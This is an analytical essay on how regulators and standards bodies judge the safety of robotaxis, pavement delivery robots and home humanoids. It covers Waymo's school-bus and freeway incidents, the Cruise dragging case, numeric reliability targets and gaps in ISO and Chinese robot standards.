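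In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. In the filing (RQ26006), the agency says that most of the incidents it identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The agency keeps the total number of incidents confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

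Most of the violations came after the fix, but that doesn't by itself show that the fix had no effect. About nine weeks passed between the faulty software's wide release in mid-September and the end of the fix's rollout, while the period after that included most of a school year. If violations had continued at a steady rate, well over half would have come after the fix. The January violation also had a different immediate cause, because a person gave the car the wrong answer. But a child beside the bus faces the same danger whatever the cause, and a company that had solved the whole problem would have had almost no violations to report after the fix.

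### The freeway ban

Waymo began offering freeway rides in California in November 2025. On 18 May 2026, several of its cars drove into active construction zones. California imposed restrictions, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. In June, it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after reports of cars driving past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late July.

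On 11 November the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing the danger to construction workers. Three of the cars had entered the closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, and another had tried to get past the Highway Patrol the next day. A spokesman told KQED that these incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective measures (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

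Waymo told the Associated Press that the construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken "effective corrective actions".

The DMV limited this order to freeways, so it did not affect Waymo's service on surface streets, where the company has its strong safety record. The DMV could have suspended Waymo's whole permit, but the April 2026 rules also allow it to restrict a fleet's size, location, speed or weather conditions.

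### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked, hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and started a routine manoeuvre to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to roughly 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met regulators the next day. The DMV later said the video it saw ended at the first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, found that staff had tried to play it in full but that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it clearly. Staff had not told the officials about the dragging. The firm found no proof of a plan to deceive anyone, but it criticised Cruise's leaders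 for poor judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, mainly on the grounds that its cars were not safe for public operation and that it had misrepresented safety information. The California Assembly Transportation Committee notes that Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its permit to test without a driver. In November Cruise recalled 950 cars for a software update that would keep them still after a similar crash.

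The Public Utilities Commission later fined Cruise $112,500. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty because the company's first crash reports had left out the dragging, and Cruise paid another $500,000 after admitting to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. The penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which was small compared with the billions General Motors had spent on Cruise, and losing its permits did the company far more damage.

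European rules partly address the car's mistake. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) explains that after an emergency stop, a fully automated vehicle in the EU may move again only once its own checks, a remote operator or both confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. But a car that misunderstands what it has hit may pass its own checks. German rules require a remote supervisor to examine the manoeuvres the car proposes for rejoining traffic, but remote staff also make mistakes, as the 2026 Austin incident shows.

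### Why a good average did not settle the matter

Waymo's published comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways and doesn't separate children from adults, so it can't show that the cars are safe around freeway construction workers or school buses, the two situations the regulator was asking about.

Cruise didn't have a good average to begin with, as Chen and Shladover's early comparison showed.

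Crash counts would also have been slow to reveal the school bus fault, since Waymo reported no collisions from it. Waymo's tests before release didn't prevent the fault, but field monitoring recorded an example within days of the wide release, and the citations began that same week. Illegal passes happen often enough to count, but a regulator that waited for injuries might not have acted until a car had hit a child.

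A regulator can use repeated failures to judge the company as well as the car. Everyone depends on the company's ability to find and fix faults when its cars enter a new city or receive a software update. If a car drives into a construction zone, that suggests a gap in the software, but if it happens again after a recall and months of corrective work, the company's tests of the fix were probably inadequate too.

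Honest reporting matters for a similar reason. If a company leaves serious events out of its reports, a regulator can't trust its crash rates, its safety case or its account of a repair. The UK Act makes it a crime, in certain circumstances, for companies to withhold safety information or give false information, and the offence is more serious if someone then dies or is seriously injured. Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid, because the DMV also judged its cars unsafe, but the dispute would then have been only about a fault that a software update could correct.

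### Do these interventions penalise safe cars?

Robotaxi companies can fairly complain that regulators notice their mistakes more than those of human drivers. When a robotaxi passed a school bus in Austin on 12 January, five other vehicles did the same, and none of them prompted a federal investigation. A driver caught doing this there pays a fine of about $300, while a fleet may face a recall or lose access to a road.

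The difference is partly justified because each fleet has one operator. A regulator can come close to correcting a whole robotaxi fleet by having one program changed, which police can't do with thousands of human drivers. Fining Waymo $300 for each of 24 violations would cost it only $7,200, which gives it little reason to change.

The objection is stronger when an intervention replaces a safer car with a more dangerous one. Suppose Waymo's Austin cars drove 50,000 miles a week during the hours when the schools wanted a pause, and human drivers would have driven all those miles instead. At the average rates for Waymo's five areas, human drivers would have 3.1 more injury crashes per million miles than Waymo's cars. The pause would add about one injury crash every six and a half weeks and prevent nearly ten illegal passes in that time, at the district's rate of 1.5 a week. It would reduce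 the number of injuries only if more than about one in ten of those passes injured somebody.

The real chance is almost certainly much lower, but 24 passes with no reported injury can't prove it, because by the rule of three they rule out only a chance above one in eight. The calculation also counts a minor rear-end collision the same as a child's death, and it depends heavily on the invented mileage. If the cars drove only 5,000 miles a week in those hours, the pause would reduce injuries even with about one pass in a hundred causing an injury.

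Waymo could have done better than either pausing service completely or running it as normal. It could have asked the school district for its bus stops and timetables and kept its cars off those streets while children were boarding. That would have prevented most of the cars' encounters with boarding children while cutting few miles of driving. The schools' demand for a guarantee was also too strict, because no operator can promise that it will never break a traffic law.

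The freeway ban is easier to defend. A car that enters a closure at speed could kill several workers, and at Waymo's current scale, keeping its cars off freeways for a few months is unlikely to lead to even one extra death. The DMV also acted only after a narrower remedy had failed. The order's main weakness is that its condition for ending, "effective corrective actions," could mean a month without an incursion or a year. Waymo therefore can't tell how much evidence it needs, and the DMV could lower its standard without the public knowing.

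### Justifying a target to a regulator

A company could resolve this by proposing a number and explaining where it comes from. For construction zones, it could start with the harm it wants to limit and work back to an event that it can count. All the figures in this example are invented:

1. The company proposes at most one serious injury to a construction worker per 500 million freeway miles. It has to defend this choice by comparing it with human drivers and with the cost of doing better.
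2. It estimates that one incursion in 100 would seriously injure somebody. The limit therefore allows one incursion per 5 million miles.
3. Its cars pass a closure every 200 miles, so they may wrongly enter one in 25,000. That is a success rate of 99.996%, or four nines per closure.
4. By the rule of three, it must pass 75,000 closures without an incursion to show this with 95% confidence. That takes 15 million miles.

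At a million freeway miles a week, the company could drive the 15 million miles in 15 weeks. Proving directly that it meets the injury limit would take 1.5 billion miles, or about 29 years. The company would have to keep safety drivers on board for the 15 million miles, because workers shouldn't bear the risk of the test. It would also have to count each time a driver had to prevent an incursion.

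The regulator should examine the second step most closely. If one incursion in 10 causes a serious injury, the permitted rate falls to one closure in 250,000 and the test takes 150 million miles. The company could support its estimate with data on how fast the cars were moving in past incursions and how close they came to workers. Three cars entering the same closure would endanger the workers three times but might reveal only one software fault.

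The company should also agree in advance when it will stop. If its cars really make one incursion per 5 million miles, and incursions are independent, the chance of two or more in any given million miles is less than 2%. Two within a million miles would therefore be a good reason to take the cars off freeways immediately. Such a rule also protects the company, because a single incursion would not automatically end the service.

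Even if the company met the target, it would still have to report every incursion and fix any fault it could remove at reasonable cost.

### Should the law contain a number?

A legal limit on deaths or injuries would clarify what "unreasonable risk" means. Companies would know the standard they had to meet before spending money on a launch, and every competitor would face the same one. A regulator would find it harder to relax the standard under pressure from a large company, or to tighten it after a crash that shocked the public. Legislators would have to state openly how many deaths they would tolerate, a decision that a phrase like "unreasonable risk" leaves to officials.

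A limit on death rates is hard to enforce because the number of deaths in a year varies by chance. Suppose the EU's indicative figure of one death per 10 million hours were binding. Waymo's fleet drives very roughly 10 million hours a year, so if it exactly met the limit, it would average one death a year. By the Poisson formula, it would still have two or more deaths in about one year in four, so a regulator that suspended fleets after a second death in a year would often punish a company that had complied. A fleet of the same size with three times the permitted death rate would have no more than one death in about one year in five, and would then avoid suspension.

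Newcomers would find it harder to demonstrate compliance. Waymo could do so in three years by driving 30 million hours without a death, but a company with 100 cars driving day and night would need 34 years to drive that many hours. A law that accepted only road evidence would therefore protect the largest operator from competition. The law could also accept simulation and safety cases, as the EU does, but its numerical limit would then imply more precision than the evidence supports.

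A numerical limit can also weaken the incentive to improve. A company well below the limit might refuse a cheap safety measure and cite the law in its defence. The limit would also become outdated, since a rate that seems demanding in 2026 may be easy to meet in 2036. And because the limit is a net figure, a company could meet it even if risk had shifted onto children.

These objections apply mainly to a fixed limit on rare harms. Laws can more easily set numerical requirements for things that inspectors can measure. The UN rule on vehicles cutting in is one example, and California requires companies to answer emergency responders within 30 seconds. Since July 2026, they must also reply within 72 hours when police report a traffic violation by a driverless car. Legislators could add a maximum speed for driving past a line of cars stopped outside a school, or a minimum detection rate for child-sized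 test figures.

For deaths and serious injuries, the EU's indicative figure seems better than either a binding limit or no figure. A company that proposes a different figure has to justify it, and a regulator can revise the guidance as the best fleets improve. But the figure helps the public only if the company must publish its chosen target and its results, with the mileage needed to check them. The California rules require companies to report their mileage to the DMV, but federal crash reporting rules still don't require mileage.

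## What standard fits robots on pavements and in homes?

Legislators setting a numerical limit for robotaxis can start from the human crash rate, but nobody has a comparable rate for people carrying a pizza along a pavement or a cup across a kitchen. However, engineers can make delivery and home robots so light, slow and weak that most of their failures hurt nobody, which they can't do with a two-tonne car.

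### Why the standard for cars does not carry over

A delivery robot may replace a driver, a cyclist or a courier on foot, and each endangers pedestrians to a different degree. Ali Kashani, who runs the pavement robot company Serve Robotics, argues in GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) that every robot trip replaces a car trip. If he is right, the fair comparison is with a delivery driver. Even then, the robot moves some of the risk from the road to the pavement, where pedestrians don't expect vehicles.

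Chicago's record shows how much the choice of unit matters in such a comparison. Serve and its rival Coco covered nearly 30,000 pavement miles there in 2025, according to GovTech's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. A man said he tripped over a Serve robot while trying to catch a bus and needed stitches. Serve said he walked away with no visible marks, though it later processed a claim for him.

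If that was the only injury, the robots injured one person in 30,000 miles. Human drivers in Waymo's cities injure a pedestrian about once in 2.9 million miles, so per mile the robots look almost 100 times worse. But at 3 mph the robots needed 10,000 hours to travel that far, while a car averaging 20 mph would take 145,000 hours to travel 2.9 million miles. Per hour, the robots look only about 15 times worse.

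One injury is far too few to establish either ratio, and a cut from a fall is usually less harmful than being hit by a car. Hours are still a better unit than distance for these machines, because a robot waiting outside a restaurant can trip somebody while standing still, and a home robot may work all day without leaving the flat.

Contact is also harder to classify for robots than for cars. A car should never touch a pedestrian, but a home robot may have to hand someone a cup or steady a person getting out of a chair. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft of the main standard for such machines, defines "allowed contact" as any contact the manufacturer permits.

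Cutting the power, the usual last resort, stops a wheeled delivery robot but makes a two-legged one fall. If a humanoid weighing 60 kg and standing 1.7 metres tall topples like a rigid pole, the fall releases about 500 joules and the top of its head hits the floor at about 16 mph. Walking at 0.5 metres per second, the same robot has only 7.5 joules of kinetic energy, so a strict speed limit does almost nothing to reduce the danger of a fall. The robot could kneel or sit down before switching off, but that requires power and working balance control, and somebody has to show how often that control fails.

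### Limiting the harm a failure can do

If a designer can limit how severe a failure is, the machine can be less reliable for the same expected harm. Coco says its robots can go only about 5 mph. The table compares a robot with a car, assuming the robot weighs 50 kg with its load and the car weighs 2,200 kg. The last column shows how much energy goes into deforming the machine and the child if the machine hits a stationary 30 kg child and the two then move together.

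| Machine | Speed | Kinetic energy | Energy absorbed in the impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery robot | 3 mph | 45 joules | 17 joules |
| Delivery robot | 5 mph | 125 joules | 47 joules |
| Car | 6 mph | 7,900 joules | 106 joules |
| Car | 17 mph | 64,000 joules | 855 joules |

At 17 mph, the car's speed when its software detected the girl in Santa Monica, it has about 1,400 times the kinetic energy of a robot at walking pace. That ratio exaggerates the difference for the child, because a heavy car keeps most of its energy and drives on. The absorbed energy is:

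½ × m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × v²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and v is the speed. By this measure, the car's impact is about 50 times worse than the robot's. If harm were proportional to absorbed energy, the robot could fail 50 times as often and cause the same harm, so its required reliability would be 1.7 nines lower. This is only a rough estimate, because injuries aren't strictly proportional to energy and a car can also run a child over.

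Low energy doesn't make an impact painless. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share a workspace with people, limits the force on each part of the body, based on when adults begin to feel pain. For a brief blow to the lower leg, the limit is 260 newtons. A robot with a bumper that works like a spring can stay within a force limit F if the bumper can compress by:

depth = m₁m₂ / (m₁ + m₂) × v² / F

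If a 50 kg robot hit a 75 kg adult, its bumper would have to compress by 21 centimetres at 3 mph to meet a limit meant for factory workers, but by only 3 centimetres at 0.5 metres per second (about 1.1 mph). A delivery robot at walking pace would therefore need a very thick bumper, whereas a home robot that slows down near people could manage with thin padding.

These limits are much easier to check than a failure rate. An inspector can weigh a robot, measure its speed and push it against a force gauge in an afternoon. Proving that a robot is 99.9999% reliable per hour takes 3 million hours of operation without a failure.

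### When a small machine causes a large harm

On 26 October 2026, a Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing against a red light in Tallinn, Estonia. A bus driver braked sharply, the bus hit the robot, and standing passengers fell. The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing* reports that up to nine people were injured. The bus's braking caused the injuries, so the robot's own weight and speed hardly mattered.

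Starship blamed the misread signal on night-time lighting, an illuminated advertisement and the alignment of the traffic lights, and rerouted its robots to avoid the junction. The city's transport company said the robot had left before the police came. Starship replied that the robot had stood beside the road for several minutes. A transport official quoted in *Delivery Robot Causes Car Accident With Nine Injuries* (Wilkins, 2026) said that leaving without meeting the legal obligations "may constitute an offense".

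A robot that crosses roads therefore needs something like a car's reliability at each crossing, even if it needs much less on the pavement. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 road crossings a day, and one in every 1,000 wrong entries into the road injures somebody. With four nines (99.99%) reliability per crossing, the fleet would make one wrong entry a day and injure someone about every three years. An operator could also have a remote worker confirm every signal at busy junctions, or choose routes that avoid those junctions.

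Two crashes in Chicago in March 2026 show why backup sensors may add less reliability than expected. A Serve robot drove through the glass wall of a bus shelter on 22 March, and a Coco robot did the same at another shelter two days later. Kashani said that three sensors on the Serve robot had failed at once, although one usually catches what another misses. If each sensor overlooked one pane of glass in 100 and their errors were independent, all three would miss only one pane in a million. But if all three overlooked the same clean panes, together they would still miss one in 100.

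Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspects that the light and the reflections were the cause. Winter dirt makes glass easier to detect, but rain washes the dirt off. His laboratory is working on an ultrasonic sensor because sound, unlike light, doesn't pass through glass.

The Coco crash also involved human error. The glass was hard to detect in dull light, and a remote operator chose to go through the shelter to get around a post. Coco retrained its operators never to do this, while Serve programmed its robots to slow down near shelters. Serve's remedy is more robust because it limits the damage even if a robot misses the glass again. 404 Media's *Delivery Robot Drives Through Bus Stop Shelter, Shattering Glass Everywhere* quotes Serve as saying that nobody reported an injury, but someone could have been sitting behind the glass.

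### Who gives way on the pavement?

Other injuries came from direct encounters. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone. In Arizona, a woman who worked as a parking attendant sued Starship in July 2026, alleging that a robot knocked her down in a university garage in the autumn of 2023, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). Wilkins gives her age as 73 and reports her claim that the robot hit her repeatedly as she tried to get up. No court has yet tested her allegations. If they are accurate, the robot needed a rule much like the one Cruise's car lacked, requiring it to stop after any contact until a person has looked at the scene.

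Stopping can create a different danger by blocking the pavement. In late August 2026, several Coco robots left their station in Chicago at the same time and crowded the pavement. The company blamed a "sidewalk deployment error" and apologised, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A runner could go around them, but a wheelchair user might have had to turn back to the last dropped kerb and continue in the road, and a blind person could have walked into them.

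The magazine Policy Options reports only a few incidents in Canada but warns that wider use could make them a larger problem for wheelchair users and other pedestrians. A standard for pavement robots should therefore limit how long and how often they block the way, even though blockages may never appear in injury counts. Operators could report how many minutes their robots left too little clear pavement for a wheelchair to pass. This would add little to operators' costs because the robots already record their position.

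Cities mostly control these machines through permits. Chicago's pilot programme, with about 100 robots, ends in May 2027 unless the city council acts. The city requires the two companies to pay for the broken shelters. In December 2025 it also added a category for robots to its complaints line. ABC7 Chicago's *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes* reports 2,500 signatures on a petition to pause deliveries until the public gets more safety data. One local politician has refused to allow the robots in his district.

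In Britain, the charity Living Streets wants a complete ban on pavement robots, according to Business Matters' *Living Streets calls for ban on delivery robots as trials spread* (2026). A ban would remove the risk, but also any benefit from replacing delivery cars. Cities could find out whether the robots do replace cars by making companies report what the robots replace as a condition of the permit.

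### Children hurt by robots

Recent incidents with children have involved humanoids, a robot dog and a restaurant robot. Around June 2026, a humanoid performing martial arts at an amusement park in Xinjiang, China, kicked a kindergarten boy in the stomach when he came close. Lim (2026), in *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach*, identifies the robot as a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree and reports that the boy was not seriously hurt. In March, another G1 injured a child when it swung its arm during a dance at a festival in Shanxi.

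The boy's parents said staff were controlling the robot, according to *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026) by RT en Español, part of the Russian state broadcaster. Engineers said it was functioning "as intended", according to Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026). Both accounts can be true. The robot may have performed the kick perfectly. A fence would have protected the boy, whereas making the robot kick more reliably would not have.

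The same applies to an accident in Wuhan in June 2026, when a robot dog outside a shop hit a two-year-old girl who had crouched down to play with it. Her family said another child was operating the robot and staff gave no warning. The shop said it normally tells children to keep their distance and would now fence off an area. This account comes from *孩子在餐厅跑动，被送餐机器人撞倒受伤，责任算谁的？* (方, 2026), an article about who is liable when a robot injures a child.

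The article also describes a case from Chaozhou, where a restaurant's delivery robot knocked down a running child under four in March 2024 and cut the child's brow. The court made the restaurant pay half the losses. It found that the restaurant hadn't proved it took adequate precautions and that the child's guardian had been careless.

It may be fair for a restaurant and a parent to split the cost of an injury this way. But a manufacturer assessing its robot's safety should count the whole injury, just as Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

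Investigators also need data to find out why a robot hit somebody. Zheng Fei, a law professor quoted in the article, points out that companies hold the operating logs, so injured people struggle to prove what went wrong. China's Supreme People's Court said in September 2026 that courts can collect evidence that a party cannot obtain. Since May, Hangzhou has encouraged companies to give each robot a code and keep records from production to scrapping. Such records could eventually provide the missing denominator if they included hours of use near people.

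### What the standards cover

Most of the relevant standards are unfinished, apply only in workplaces, or both.

| Document | Status | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482, service robots | 2014 edition; its replacement was a final draft in June 2026 | Homes, shops and other public places |
| ISO 10218-2, industrial robot applications | Published February 2025 | Workplaces |
| ISO 25785-1, robots that must balance | Committee draft in June 2026 | Workplaces closed or restricted to the public |
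| ISO 25874, rules common to all robots | Working draft | Workplaces and public places |
| EU Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | Applies from January 2027 | Machines sold in the EU |
| China's first six humanoid standards | Published; in force from April 2027 | Humanoid robots |

ISO 13482 comes closest to covering a home with children. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists the standard's revision as a final draft in the approval phase. Intertek's *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300* already refers to a 2026 edition, so the final version may have been published since June.

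The 2024 draft covers collisions, falls, loss of power and decisions the robot makes by itself. It sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, so it would not have applied to the crossing in Tallinn. It defines a hazardous force as one that creates "an unacceptable risk", so each manufacturer has to work out how much force that is for its own robot. According to a footnote, the data in some of the standards the draft relies on, including one on how fast people's limbs approach a machine, may not suit children or elderly people.

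The force limits in ISO/TS 15066 have the same weakness, since they came from tests on adults. According to Humanoid Liability, a website on legal risks, ISO has since merged the specification into *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), which covers industrial robots. Neither document was written with children in mind.

A limit based on adult pain can't show what is safe for a kindergarten child, whose head may also be level with the robot's hands. Lim gives the force of a G1's kick as about 100 newtons. The specification allows 110 newtons of steady force on an adult worker's abdomen and twice that in a brief blow, so by Lim's estimate the kick that doubled the boy over in Xinjiang would have been acceptable in a factory. That estimate may be too low, since 100 newtons is roughly the weight of a 10 kg object at rest and a swinging leg can briefly exert much more.

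Existing standards also leave a gap for robots that must actively balance. According to BSI, Britain's standards body, the rules for industrial robots don't address the risks of moving around, and those for driverless trucks exclude machines that balance actively. ISO's draft standard, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill this gap, but only in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes household robots, among others, and refers readers to standards such as ISO 13482 for these. A humanoid could therefore meet the new standard for warehouse work without any evidence that it would be safe if it fell near a toddler.

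ISO is also drafting common rules for both settings. The draft, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, notes that people of "any age or ability" might use service robots. It is still at an early stage, though, and excludes robots covered by ISO 13482.

The EU Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive, sets general safety requirements. Manufacturers can usually show that they meet them by following a recognised standard, and the 2024 draft of ISO 13482 includes an annex for this purpose. The regulation also requires an outside body to assess machines whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers may argue that this requirement doesn't apply to a model that stops learning before sale, although such a model can misjudge a child just as easily.

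China has gone furthest in setting numerical standards for humanoids. According to the Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比* (2026), the new standards suggest a top speed of 0.5 metres per second near people and require a robot to update its information about its own joints and posture at least 200 times a second. In December 2026 the industry ministry invited comments on nine further mandatory standards, including one on the electrical safety of humanoids (MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026)).

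*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most dealt with physical safety and far fewer with standards or cybersecurity. It also found that the use of safety standards in research lags behind the technology.

### A home with a toddler

The Chinese standards also set minimum success rates. A robot must succeed in at least 90% of attempts to pick up a rigid object with one arm, and 85% for objects that bend or break easily. E Lei, whose organisation led the drafting of one of the standards, calls such figures a floor, and the best robots may do much better. The drafters settled on them in talks with leading manufacturers, start-ups and customers, so they indicate what the industry thinks a new humanoid should be able to do.

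A 90% success rate is one nine of reliability, and 85% falls short of that. A robot that succeeds at 90% of its grasps would complete a ten-grasp chore only 35% of the time, unless it detected its mistakes and tried again. Those failures are mainly a nuisance for the owner, but a toddler's safety depends on what happens in the 10% of grasps that fail, since a dropped sock is harmless but a dropped kettle could scald her.

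Suppose a home robot handles 50 objects a day, or 18,250 a year, and the tolerated risk is one injured toddler per 1,000 homes each year. That risk level is invented, and many parents would want a lower one. The table shows how the required success rate depends on how often a failure injures a toddler.

| Share of failures that injure the toddler | Failures allowed per home per year | Success rate needed | Whole nines per object |
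|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.1 | 99.9995% | 5 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 99.995% | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 99.5% | 2 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | 94.5% | 1 |

A robot that only just met the 90% minimum would fail 1,825 times a year, which is too often even for the last row of the table. If one in 1,000 of its failures hurt the child, it would injure her nearly twice a year. To reach the tolerated level, it would have to fail about 1,800 times less often, a gain of 3.3 nines. If only one failure in a million caused injury, the required gain would fall by three nines, to 0.3.

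Padded arms, weak motors and a low speed make a robot safer, but they only limit the force of its own body. A robot needs very little force to leave a stair gate open, put a bottle of tablets on a low table or drop a coin where a toddler can swallow it, and it might do all of these while completing its task. Neither force measurements nor grasping success rates would reveal these hazards.

The manufacturer could instead block the robot from the most dangerous tasks, such as handling knives, medicines and hot liquids or opening stair gates, until there is evidence that it can do each one safely. Such a block works only if the robot recognises the object, so recognition needs its own reliability target. An owner can add protection that doesn't depend on recognition, such as by locking medicines in a cupboard.

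Keeping the toddler away from the robot also reduces the risk. If she is in the same room for only one task in ten, the risk from falls and collisions drops by about a factor of ten, as much as it would with another nine of reliability. But a robot that is supposed to stop whenever she comes in has to detect her, and small children half hidden by furniture are likely to be among the hardest people to detect. Parents could run the robot behind a closed door while she naps, provided that it can't open the door.
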